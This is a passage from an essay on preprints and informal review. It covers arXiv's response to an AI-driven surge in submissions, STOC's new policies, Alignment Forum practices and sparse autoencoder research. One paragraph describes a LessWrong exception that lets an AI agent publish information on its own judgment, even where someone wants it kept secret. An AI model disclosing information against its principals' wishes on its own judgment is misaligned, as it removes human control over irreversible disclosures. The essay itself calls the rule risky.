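In the same study, 41% of the 2.8 million preprints had reached a journal or conference, but the rate varied widely by field. More than 80% of biology preprints from 2017 had been published, but fewer than 10% of those on RePEc, one of the economics servers. Lin and colleagues found a high rate in computer science too. Of 141,961 arXiv preprints from 2008 to 2017, 66% had been published under the same title and another 11% under a new one. They needed a language model to match the roughly 15,600 retitled papers, which a simple title search would have counted as unpublished.

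### Preprints in the pandemic

Biologists had little experience with preprints until bioRxiv opened in 2013. Its founder, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, launched medRxiv in June 2019, six months before the first reports of COVID-19. Both servers screen submissions for plagiarism and completeness. They also reject material that might endanger public health or biosecurity, so someone other than the author considers, if only briefly, whether a finding could do harm.

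According to a count that Xie and colleagues cite, preprint servers hosted 37.5% of early papers on COVID-19, and scientists posted up to 250 new preprints a week. bioRxiv stopped accepting papers that predicted treatments from computer calculations alone. Doctors, journalists and governments read the preprints as they appeared, so it mattered whether peer review would later change the conclusions.

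*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared roughly 200 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv with the versions that journals had published by the end of April 2020. About half were on COVID-19. The number of figures and tables hardly changed. The conclusions in the abstract changed in a definite way in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes altered the strength or detail of a claim without overturning it.

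An earlier study, *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues, 2020), used a questionnaire to check whether papers reported details such as how many animals the researchers used and how they chose them. It compared 76 bioRxiv preprints from 2016 with 76 journal articles, and then 56 preprints with their own published versions. In both comparisons, the journal articles reported about five percentage points more of the items. Peer review, or the extra time that came with it, seems to have made papers slightly more complete.

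Neither study shows that the preprints were correct. A preprint may agree with its published version because it was sound, or because the reviewers missed the same mistake the authors did. A paper can also report every detail of a badly designed experiment.

The larger gap concerns preprints that no journal published. Brierley and colleagues could only include papers that had passed peer review within about four months, and those may have needed the fewest changes. When Xie and colleagues collected their data, 32% of medRxiv's preprints had been published, which left 68% with no published version to compare. The figure of 17.2% would have been the same whether half of those were badly wrong or none were. Some were probably good papers still under review, while others may have been abandoned by authors who had found a mistake. To judge them, someone would have to assess the preprints directly.

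### Who comments on a preprint

Readers could in principle do this work in public, because both servers have comment sections. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) found that only 3,850 of the 52,736 preprints posted in 2020 (7.3%) had received a comment by March 2021. Biology and medicine had unusually high public attention that year.

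The comments were often useful. The researchers read 1,921 of them, including 1,125 from people other than the authors. About 62% of these outside comments contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, usually about interpretation, study design or data collection, the same subjects journal reviewers raise. But the median comment was 43 words long, and nobody had to answer it. The 7.3% figure leaves out criticism on social media, on blogs and in private emails, so it is a low estimate of how many preprints drew any response, but a better estimate of how many had criticism attached where later readers would see it.

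On 31 January 2020, a group in Delhi posted a preprint on bioRxiv about four short stretches of the new coronavirus's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The group reported an "uncanny" similarity between these stretches and parts of HIV, and wrote that it was unlikely to be a coincidence. People who suspected that someone had built the virus in a laboratory shared the preprint widely.

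Biologists objected within hours that matches this short often occur by chance, which was easy to check. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and some of the stretches were only six amino acids long. If all 20 kinds were equally common, a particular string of six would appear by chance about once in 64 million positions, and public databases hold billions of positions. Searches found the same strings in many other organisms. Several of the stretches also appeared in a related bat coronavirus, which suggested a natural origin.

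The authors withdrew the paper on 2 February, two days after posting it, and said they would revise it in response to comments on their methods and interpretation. *Science* took more than 14 years to retract the arsenic paper. Authors can withdraw a preprint quickly because they don't need an editor's agreement, and this group was also willing to respond to criticism. But in April the French virologist Luc Montagnier, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, repeated the idea in broadcast interviews and cited the withdrawn study as support.

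Like arsenic life and LK-99, this claim was famous. It was also unusually easy to test, since anyone with an internet connection could run the search that undermined it. The servers depended on readers to find mistakes, and readers focused on the papers in the news.

### The surge after late 2025

Preprint numbers then began to rise much faster, this time outside biology. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its announcement of new limits, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The previous doubling had taken eight years.

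Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, examined when the growth changed and in which fields. He used paper counts and metadata rather than trying to detect AI-written text, because detectors are unreliable and AI models keep changing. For each field, he fitted a steady growth rate to the monthly counts from January 2022 to November 2025, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays. He then extended the trend to September 2026 and measured how far the actual counts rose above it.

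The first of two changes came in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and was due to the boom in AI research. Computer science papers grew by 24% a year from 2022 to 2025, while all other papers grew by 8%, close to arXiv's usual rate. So in their first years, chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields, though they may have changed how people wrote them. The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026 and was strongest outside computer science.

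| Field, without papers also listed under computer science | Above trend, Dec 2025 to Sept 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27% | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | 26% | 15% | 38% |
| Quantum physics | 18% | 13% | 34% |
| Economics | 17% | 23% | 34% |
| Condensed matter physics | 12% | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Quantitative biology | −12% | 20% | −3% |

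The growth columns compare January to September with the same months a year earlier. Growth in mathematics sped up through the year, and the September total rose from 3,945 papers to 8,203.

Contaldi links the second change to AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, including writing and running the code for an analysis. Several companies released such models in late 2025, two to four months before the break. Growth was largest in fields where a researcher can do all the work at a desk. Within mathematics, the number of papers on differential geometry nearly tripled, while numerical analysis and optimisation, the most computational subfields, grew by a factor of 1.6.

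Particle physics allows a closer comparison because theorists and experimenters share conferences and a publishing culture. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. But both groups were about 15% above their earlier trends, so this comparison only partly supports the explanation.

His third piece of evidence is the number of authors per paper. Single-author papers increased by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics, much faster than multi-author papers. In quantitative biology they increased by 44%, even though the field's total fell. In experimental particle physics, where papers report the work of large teams, the share of single-author papers did not rise. A lone researcher with an agent may now be able to finish work that used to need a student or a colleague.

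Contaldi accepts that the evidence is circumstantial. Something else that affected theoretical fields early in 2026 would have left the same pattern, though he knows of no candidate. His explanation also fits poorly with a survey of scientists, which found that economists were the keenest users of one popular coding agent and mathematicians the least keen, even though mathematics grew most. He answers that growth depends on whether the tools can do a field's central task, not on how many people have adopted a particular product. That is reasonable, but he arrived at it after seeing the pattern, so it needs testing on new data.

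For his own paper, Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, collected the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft, while he gave it directions in about 60 messages. A complete draft took three and three-quarter hours, and he estimates that a comparable analysis done the usual way would have taken at least a working week.

None of this shows that the additional papers are bad. Contaldi's data don't measure quality, and some of the new mathematics may be valuable, since AI systems can now help people solve open problems.

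### How arXiv tightened its rules

arXiv began with papers that report no new results. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would consider review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. 404 Media quotes arXiv's reason, that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write". The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. As The Decoder points out, arXiv had never officially accepted either type. Moderators had let them in at their discretion, and arXiv may extend the stricter practice to other fields.

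This rule matters for alignment, where many papers argue about how future AI systems might fail and do not report an experiment. Researchers must now get such a paper accepted by a journal or conference first, or post it somewhere else.

The next rule, in force since 21 January 2026, requires first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before then, an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, told the science journalist Jones (2026) that the aim was mainly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. The rule also requires outsiders with good results but no contacts to find an endorser.

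In May arXiv announced a year's suspension for authors who submit AI output that they have not checked. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who advises arXiv, gave another example in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*: a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. After the suspension, the author can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. The penalty gives authors a reason to read what they submit, but it will mostly catch careless authors, because someone who deletes the note and still invents the numbers may escape.

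The broadest limit took effect on 1 October 2026. Each person can now submit at most two papers per calendar month, across all subjects, and have no more than three under consideration at any time. Rejected papers count towards the two. arXiv had introduced the limit of three in 2024, as the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) noted. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write independent papers, and moderators could deal individually with the few who far exceeded it. AI removed that limit. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. She calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

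Dietterich gave a further reason in a statement quoted by Gault (2026). A fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's good papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who slice one study into several articles.

Avasthi (2026), a longtime advocate of open science, objects that how fast science enters the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare. She argues that a researcher whose agents run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the answers. She is right that the cap applies regardless of quality, since a prolific author's third sound paper must wait as long as a third worthless one. But without a cap, the moderators would still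 have had the same number of hours, and careful authors would have spent longer in the queue.

Whether the cap will reduce the load is less clear. It applies to the person who submits and not to every author, so, as the blogger telescoper (2026) observed, members of a large collaboration can take turns. Contaldi's figures also suggest that prolific authors are not the main source of growth, at least in mathematics. The number of papers in September was 2.08 times that of a year before, which he splits into three factors:

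- There were 1.64 times as many different authors.
- Each author appeared on 1.14 times as many papers.
- Papers had fewer authors each, which accounts for a factor of about 1.11.

The first factor accounts for two-thirds of the growth. The cap could have affected at most 23.5% of the September papers, because only those had an author who appeared on three or more papers that month. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in all of October 2025.

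Dietterich and Contaldi may both be right. Contaldi analysed papers that arXiv had posted, but moderators also spend time on papers they reject. A few people who submit many hopeless manuscripts could take up much of that time and barely appear in his data. If so, the cap could save moderators time without much reducing the number of papers readers see.

### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

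Rejecting large numbers of papers is harder for a conference, which has a fixed deadline and a limited number of reviewers. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and submissions to several of these have risen sharply. ICLR, one of the largest in machine learning, received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

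STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its organisers had a particular fear for the 2027 meeting. AI tools now make it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The paper might be correct, but its author could not answer questions after the talk. Since part of the point of a conference is for people to learn from one another, the committee of 99 researchers voted for several experiments:

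- **A cap.** Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- **Names.** Submissions are no longer anonymous, so that authors stand behind their work and the committee can find reviewers without conflicts of interest more easily.
- **Public submissions.** Every paper is public from the start, which should discourage authors from sending in a rushed draft. It also lets reviewers use AI tools without leaking a confidential manuscript.
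- **A video.** One of the authors must explain the paper on camera for 20 to 30 minutes.

The STOC call for papers allows authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose it. It also requires authors to submit each paper to arXiv before the deadline of 2 November. This requirement can conflict with arXiv's cap on submissions. Someone with five finished papers and no co-authors to submit some of them could not have put them all on arXiv in October.

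STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible and a real author, although AI can help prepare the slides. The video cannot supply a missing proof or correct an error. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but if the talk is poor, they may reject the paper without considering its technical merits. This could be harsh on a good mathematician who speaks badly or is working in a second language. Reviewers are not supposed to judge polish, but they may find it hard to tell whether a speaker is nervous or doesn't understand the work.

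Submissions rose despite the rules. The two previous meetings had each drawn about 800, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new policies. The public STOC list has 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, each member has about 50 to read, up from about 24. Nobody can tell how many submissions there would have been without the cap and the video. As in mathematics, a cap of five does little if most of the growth comes from people who each submit one or two papers.

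### What a preprint still signals

A complete paper used to be some evidence of its author's effort and ability. Writing a plausible article in number theory took weeks and knowledge that few people had, so one written by a stranger was probably worth ten minutes of a reader's time. Moderators could also filter submissions reasonably well with a quick look at their form, because the form was hard to imitate.

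The same applies to other signs of quality. Lin and colleagues found that computer science preprints that were later published tended to have detailed abstracts and introductions, long lists of respectable references, several authors, careful revisions and available code. Those were useful clues for papers from before 2018, but an agent can now write the abstract, gather the references and produce the code in an afternoon. Having several authors is harder to fake, but it would be unfair to dismiss everyone who works alone just as more people become able to work that way.

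A preprint's date is as reliable as ever, but in some fields it may matter less than it used to. If many people can set an agent to work on the same open problem, several may post a solution within a few weeks, and coming first by three days will be little evidence of anyone's ability. In structural biology, researchers already lose no citations when they finish just behind a competitor.

An author's name on a preprint may count for more now that arXiv can suspend the author for a year. The caps could also help modestly, because an author who can submit only two papers a month has a reason to choose the best two and to combine small results into a larger paper. But authors may never post a short negative result, because it would use up half the month's allowance. Researchers who want to share such results will need somewhere else to post them.

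Readers are the scarcer resource. Only 7.3% of biomedical preprints drew a public comment in 2020. If the number of papers doubles while the number of readers stays the same, the proportion checked in public will probably fall. Formal peer review is short of reviewers too. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for one major machine learning conference in late 2025. arXiv's rules on review articles and suspended authors give peer reviewers more work.

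Preprints remain useful as the public copy that people discuss and cite, and both STOC and the new Alignment Journal require authors to post one. But readers now need a further reason to trust a preprint. In mathematics, a machine-checked proof can provide that reason, whoever wrote the paper. In experimental work, raw data and working code help only if somebody examines them. STOC's video tests whether the author understands the result, and it is one of the few tests that an AI agent cannot simply take on the author's behalf. The conference will not make the videos public, however, so a reader who finds the paper on arXiv still has to judge it from the text.

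## The Alignment Forum and informal review

Alignment researchers can post on the Alignment Forum when they have a short negative result, or an argument that arXiv would want accepted by a journal first. The site opened for testing in July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015, according to *AI Alignment Forum* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The older site hosted highly technical discussion of one approach to alignment. LessWrong's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that the older site's design made it hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join.

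The team that runs LessWrong built the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, in 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and his writing drew many people who shared his interest in AI to the site.

### A forum instead of a journal

The Alignment Forum's developers counted 50 to 100 people working on alignment in 2018. These people published on company blogs, personal websites and LessWrong, and had no good place to discuss one another's work. In the founding FAQ, the LessWrong team wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal. They chose a website because they expected it to allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They also wanted to help newcomers, which the lead developer, Habryka (2018),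 called a core goal in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. The site launched with several series of introductory posts.

It was difficult for the Alignment Forum to serve both researchers and newcomers. Nearly all the researchers the developers consulted said they would avoid a forum where anyone could post, because they expected the discussion to be poor. But a closed forum would have given newcomers nowhere to start. So the developers let anyone read the forum, allowed only members to post there directly, and copied everything to LessWrong, where anyone could comment.

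The forum's developers also invited unfinished work, including any thought a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. Early users wanted to see informal discussion almost as often as new research. When the developers asked 34 of them how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5, informal discussion of research methods and assumptions averaged 4.1, compared with 4.4 for new theoretical research and 4.2 for new machine learning research.

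### How a post reaches the forum

Suppose a graduate student finds that a popular test for deception in AI models fails on long conversations. She is not a member of the Alignment Forum, so she posts her result on LessWrong. If it is her first post there, a moderator has to approve it. After that, anyone can read it, vote and comment.

A forum member or administrator who thinks the post will interest alignment researchers can promote it, or comments, to the Alignment Forum. Once her post is there, the student can reply directly to comments on it. Since August 2021 she has also been able to submit a post to the forum herself and wait a few days for a decision, according to the AI Alignment Forum's updated FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* If her supervisor is a member, he can publish there without waiting for a decision, and the site then copies his post to LessWrong.

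Nobody at any stage has to check whether the test really fails. Members decide only whether their colleagues will want to read about it, and the forum's managers accept that they will miss some good posts. The FAQ also describes no step for checking whether a finding is dangerous, so the author decides what is safe to post unless a moderator intervenes.

Having two sites can also slow error correction. If a stranger comments on LessWrong about a flaw in the student's data, the comment appears on the Alignment Forum only after someone promotes it. The developers have said that good comments are usually promoted within a day. Until then, people who read the post on the forum do not see the objection.

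### Who may become a member

In August 2021 the AI Alignment Forum had only 50 to 100 members, although several hundred researchers had contributed. The forum is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited by a person's work, so working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

Before the rules changed in 2021, one academic applied three times to join the Alignment Forum and got an answer only through a personal contact. The applicant also could not reply to comments on a post they had co-written, and warned that the forum might look like an old boys' club. The developers apologised and blamed a software bug for the problem with replies. They said they did not answer every application, but used them to inform later rounds of invitations. They set a high bar for membership because each member can promote anyone's work, which makes a member more like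 a curator than an author. They also pointed out that anyone can read the forum, whereas most academic discussion happens in private.

This is a good argument for choosing members carefully, but it does not justify leaving applicants to guess the standard. Journals also choose their editors privately, but they tell every author whether they have accepted the paper. If nobody promotes a LessWrong post, its author cannot tell whether members rejected it or never saw it. Direct submission partly solves this, because the author gets a decision.

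### What the votes measure

According to LessWrong's general FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this", so readers can upvote a post because it is original or clearly written, without checking its argument.

Users earn karma when others upvote their posts and comments, and lose it when others downvote them. A normal vote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. By holding down the button, a user can cast a strong vote, and its weight depends on the user's karma. jimrandomh and other contributors list the weights on the site, including these:

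| Voter's karma | Weight of a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

One strong downvote from a user with 25,000 karma cancels the normal upvotes of ten newcomers. Posts with higher scores stay near the top of the homepage for longer, so votes affect who reads a post as well as how good it looks.

Each post on the Alignment Forum has two scores, one for the forum and one for LessWrong. Votes from people with Alignment Forum voting rights change both scores, while votes from other LessWrong users change only the LessWrong score. Comparing the two can help a reader see whether alignment researchers valued a post as much as the general audience did.

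Critics worry that weighted votes reward agreement. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post about the similar system on the EA Forum, argues that a fairly small group can decide which discussions everyone sees, and that this encourages groupthink. The system can also reinforce itself, since users with a lot of karma have more say in who gets karma next.

Defenders of karma-weighted voting answer that on most websites, whoever turns up when something becomes popular decides its score, and that experienced users are a better guide. Vote weight also grows much more slowly than karma. A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma counts for less than twice as much as one from a user with 1,000. LessWrong users can also record whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they think it is worth reading.

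These answers make it less likely that a few users will bury a good post, but popular users may still share blind spots. To find out how well karma tracks quality, researchers could ask outside experts to rate a random sample of technical posts without seeing their karma, then compare the ratings with the karma scores.

### Curation and the annual review

LessWrong's moderators also curate about three posts a week that they consider especially insightful, well written or important, and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 the emails went to more than 30,000 people, and over half usually opened them, but the moderators do not promise that they have checked a curated post's results.

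A slower assessment follows in the annual review, which LessWrong describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Each winter, users nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous year, which are by then one to two years old. The organisers want this delay so that excitement about a post can fade and people have time to notice its flaws.

The final vote is quadratic, according to LessWrong's outline of the process. Each voter has a budget of points, and the number of points needed to support a post rises with the square of the strength of support. Giving one post three units of support uses as many points as giving one unit each to nine posts. Voters can show that they care strongly about a post, but this leaves them fewer points for others.

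LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 94 people wrote reviews of posts from 2024. Across all topics, 196 posts received at least one review and a positive vote total, and the site chose 50 to display as the best of the year. The person who announced the results said that not many of the reviews had influenced their own voting. A reader commenting on the launch post, *Are we full of bullshit?*, asked why posts with no reviews could advance to the final vote. The post includes a joke that the community argues every year about whether the review is worth the time.

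The annual review can identify ideas that people still find useful after a year, which a journal's referees cannot do before publication. But it comes too late to stop a mistake from spreading. Criticism as early as Rosie Redfield's of the arsenic paper has to come from ordinary comments on the post.

### Text written by AI

LessWrong began restricting AI-written text in March 2025. Under its first policy, the site told established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, to verify everything in it, and to avoid the typical AI assistant style. First-time authors could not use any AI text.

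The current rules date from March 2026. If a language model wrote or substantially revised a passage, the author must put it in a labelled block that names the model. Light editing, code and help with research need no label. Software scans the rest of the post and rejects the post if that text looks too much like a model's. LessWrong's reason is that an author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim should not have to answer that a model wrote the sentence and that, on rereading it, they are not so sure.

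Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected that requiring AI writing to go in a labelled block would cover several of his own popular posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's model Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He thought readers would assume the text in a labelled block was worthless and skip it. The moderators replied that his posts were fine because they did not regard light editing of a dictated draft as AI writing. They offered to look at borderline cases before publication, but did not want to let authors decide for themselves, because even users with a lot of karma had misjudged how much a model had changed their text.

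An automatic check could also reject an honest author by mistake. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, tested Pangram, the commercial detector that LessWrong uses, on 1,226 passages posted on the site before 2020. The detector flagged none of them, even though Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, had picked passages likely to fool it. This result would be unlikely if the detector wrongly flagged more than about one passage in 400. However, Pangram's makers may have trained it on these posts, and the test does not measure how much AI text the detector misses.

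Ruby also ran it on 80 submissions from new users and 80 from established users from each of several years. Between 2024 and 2026, the share it flagged rose from 16% to 74% for new users and from 3% to 6% for established users. Without screening, moderators and readers would probably spend much of their time on text that the submitters had not written.

The policy covers only who writes the text. An author who has an AI agent run every experiment needs no label if she describes the results herself. Like the video that STOC requires, the rule is meant to ensure that someone understands the work and can answer questions about it.

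An AI agent can normally post only if a human vouches for the text. LessWrong has kept one exception from the 2025 policy. An agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if someone wants it kept secret. LessWrong advises agents to contact a moderator if they are unsure. This rule is risky for information hazards because the agent judges first and a moderator cannot undo the disclosure.

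### What speed and comments add

An Alignment Forum member can publish an argument in the morning and read objections to it the same afternoon, whereas a machine learning conference is considered fast if it returns reviews within four months. This speed suits a field whose researchers still disagree about which problems to work on. Forum users can also explore an odd idea that a referee might reject for not fitting an established research programme, before anyone knows whether it will lead to a paper. Polymath contributors explored half-formed proofs in much the same way.

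The Alignment Forum has attracted more public discussion than biomedical preprints, few of which draw any public comment. By August 2021, researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about 4.5 comments per post. But the forum was built for discussion, the comment count includes authors' replies, and a few long arguments could account for many of the comments.

These totals do not show how many posts received a substantive technical comment or later became papers. To find out, researchers would have to sample posts at random, read the comments for specific criticisms of the methods or reasoning, and search for later papers by the same authors. Until they do, the number of comments measures activity and is only weak evidence that someone has checked the work.

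### Trying to review posts in depth

Researchers tend to comment on posts close to their own work, so an unfashionable technical post may get little expert attention. In early 2021 three forum users, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, tried to improve on this by asking readers to suggest posts, which they would review as thoroughly as a good journal referee. They also wanted to learn whether alignment researchers can give useful feedback on work far from their own. In March they published a review of Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on what AI developers could do with vastly more computing power, and in June they published a review of Abram Demski's research agenda on learning norms. At that pace, three volunteers could review only a tiny fraction of the forum's posts, which were appearing at a rate of about two a day.

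At the end of 2022, the annual review covered posts from 2021, including 88 on alignment. To involve more people, the forum's developers encouraged researchers who had asked for more peer review to write reviews. Several researchers had doubts. One argued that reviewers would need to reason better than the authors to catch their mistakes, and did not expect this to happen. Another participant replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes. This reply is convincing for plain errors, such as the wrong figure that a reader spotted in Redfield's blog post.

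A more serious doubt was that reviewers would repeat old arguments about whether a whole approach to alignment was worthwhile and say little about the details. Academic referees can concentrate on details because their field mostly agrees on which problems matter. Alignment researchers do not agree on this, which the developers gave as one reason they were reluctant to set up an official review process. One participant suggested that each review should assess the importance of the work separately from whether its details are right. Two researchers who disagree about the value of an approach could then still agree that an experiment lacks a control.

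The extra work of reviewing in public is harder to avoid. One researcher who gave authors detailed feedback in private estimated that writing it for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because strangers need more background and the standard would have to be higher. Colleagues who review drafts privately often share the author's assumptions, and later readers cannot see their objections. Authors probably seek too little criticism from outside their own circle because it is less comfortable to receive. Given the work that public review takes, some people still think nothing needs fixing, since researchers are good at sending drafts to colleagues.

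### Credit outside the forum

The Alignment Forum gives credit for small results by publishing them with a date, a name and a public karma score. Heesen's argument for sharing requires credit to match difficulty, but karma depends on what readers want to see more of. A readable essay may get more karma than a laborious negative result that only a dozen people can follow.

Karma also counts for little elsewhere. The academic who had trouble joining did not want to publish a long review of interpretability research only on LessWrong, because other academics would see it as a site about rationality. They had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum.

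An author can do both by posting early for comments and submitting a paper later. This works well for people who know how to write a conference paper, which doctoral students may spend a year or two learning. Independent researchers often have nobody to teach them. Alignment researchers also complain that conference reviewers know little about their subject and object to things that don't matter. This was one reason some of them wanted a specialist journal, and the field now has one, the Alignment Journal.

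### A laboratory meeting in public

Companies can also publish unfinished work on their own websites. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the computations inside language models, posts short notes in monthly collections. In the September 2025 *Circuits Updates*, the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Some notes report work that the team expects to publish more fully, while others make minor points that it will probably never turn into a paper.

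One note from that month concerns features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers find them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, and this line of work developed partly through forum posts. In the note, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the features active when a model read an English text with those active when it read the French translation. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, the same calculation that researchers used to compare Polymath posts.

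The overlap grew as the texts got longer. This might have been an artefact of features that fire by mistake or respond only to a word's position in the text. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and represent the two languages more similarly.

To find out, the researchers compared the model's features on only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then on only the last. Features for sentences with the same meaning overlapped more at the end of a paragraph than at the start. Sentence length could not explain the difference, because last sentences are no longer than first ones on average. For unrelated sentences, the overlap was smaller at the end. The researchers took this as evidence for the second explanation, which they admitted they had favoured from the start.

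The result is too small for most journals, but it could save other researchers from misreading the same measurement. The team labels its notes as preliminary, which warns readers more clearly than a polished preprint would. But that warning may be lost if someone cites the result in a paper without it.

Public research notes of this kind are still far from an open notebook like Jean-Claude Bradley's. Anthropic's team chooses what to write up, and a colleague edited the note on features. Readers don't see the comparisons that the researchers ran but left out.

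Readers of *Circuits Updates* also cannot tell what the team has never tried, whereas Bradley could tell this from Todd's notebook. If the notes never mention a method, the team may have ignored it, or may have spent three months finding out that it does not work. Another laboratory could then spend the same three months on it. But a company that posted everything would show its competitors how its models work, and some of those details might help them build more powerful ones.

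## Sparse autoencoders: a line of alignment research done in public

Companies sometimes publish disappointing results from methods they spent months on. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on the Alignment Forum that sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for finding features inside language models, had performed worse than a much simpler method on a safety task. The team decided to put its effort elsewhere for the time being. Alignment researchers had taken up sparse autoencoders after a forum post in December 2022, and they did so much of the work in public that outsiders can trace who had each idea, who doubted it and when.

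### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, the activity of its artificial neurons. Researchers want to work out from these numbers what the model is representing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

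A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate the overlapping patterns. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope each feature has a meaning people can recognise. A forum explainer from June 2023, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, gives a hypothetical example in which a model outputs "prince" because its activity is 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young.

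Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. During training, it adjusts its dictionary to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here x is the model's activity and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The c's are the feature strengths, which are never negative. The second term is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the c's to zero, and researchers choose α to set the penalty's weight.

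Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activity 3 and 4, and the dictionary has three features. Feature A is one unit of the first neuron, B is one unit of the second, and C is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. The autoencoder can rebuild the activity exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. If α is 0.1, the first version has a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 and the second a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training favours the single feature. But the loss does not depend on whether C means anything, so researchers have to check that another way.

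### From a forum post to two papers, 2022 to 2023

*[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture, drew alignment researchers to the method. They could not check a dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. So they generated artificial activity from features they had chosen, twice as many as there were neurons, and tested whether an autoencoder could find them. To their slight surprise, it recovered nearly all of them, as long as the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

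On a small language model, the results looked so different from those on the artificial test that the team could not tell whether the features were genuine. They posted anyway so that others could build on the test in parallel, but left out their code to save time. An Anthropic researcher commented that a team there was doing very similar work, and the two groups compared methods.

Other researchers soon repeated the artificial test. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, included public code because Conjecture's code was proprietary, and it mentions two other replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Over the summer, Hoagy Cunningham and others moved on to small language models and described their progress in forum posts. Anthropic had already outlined its attempts in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*.

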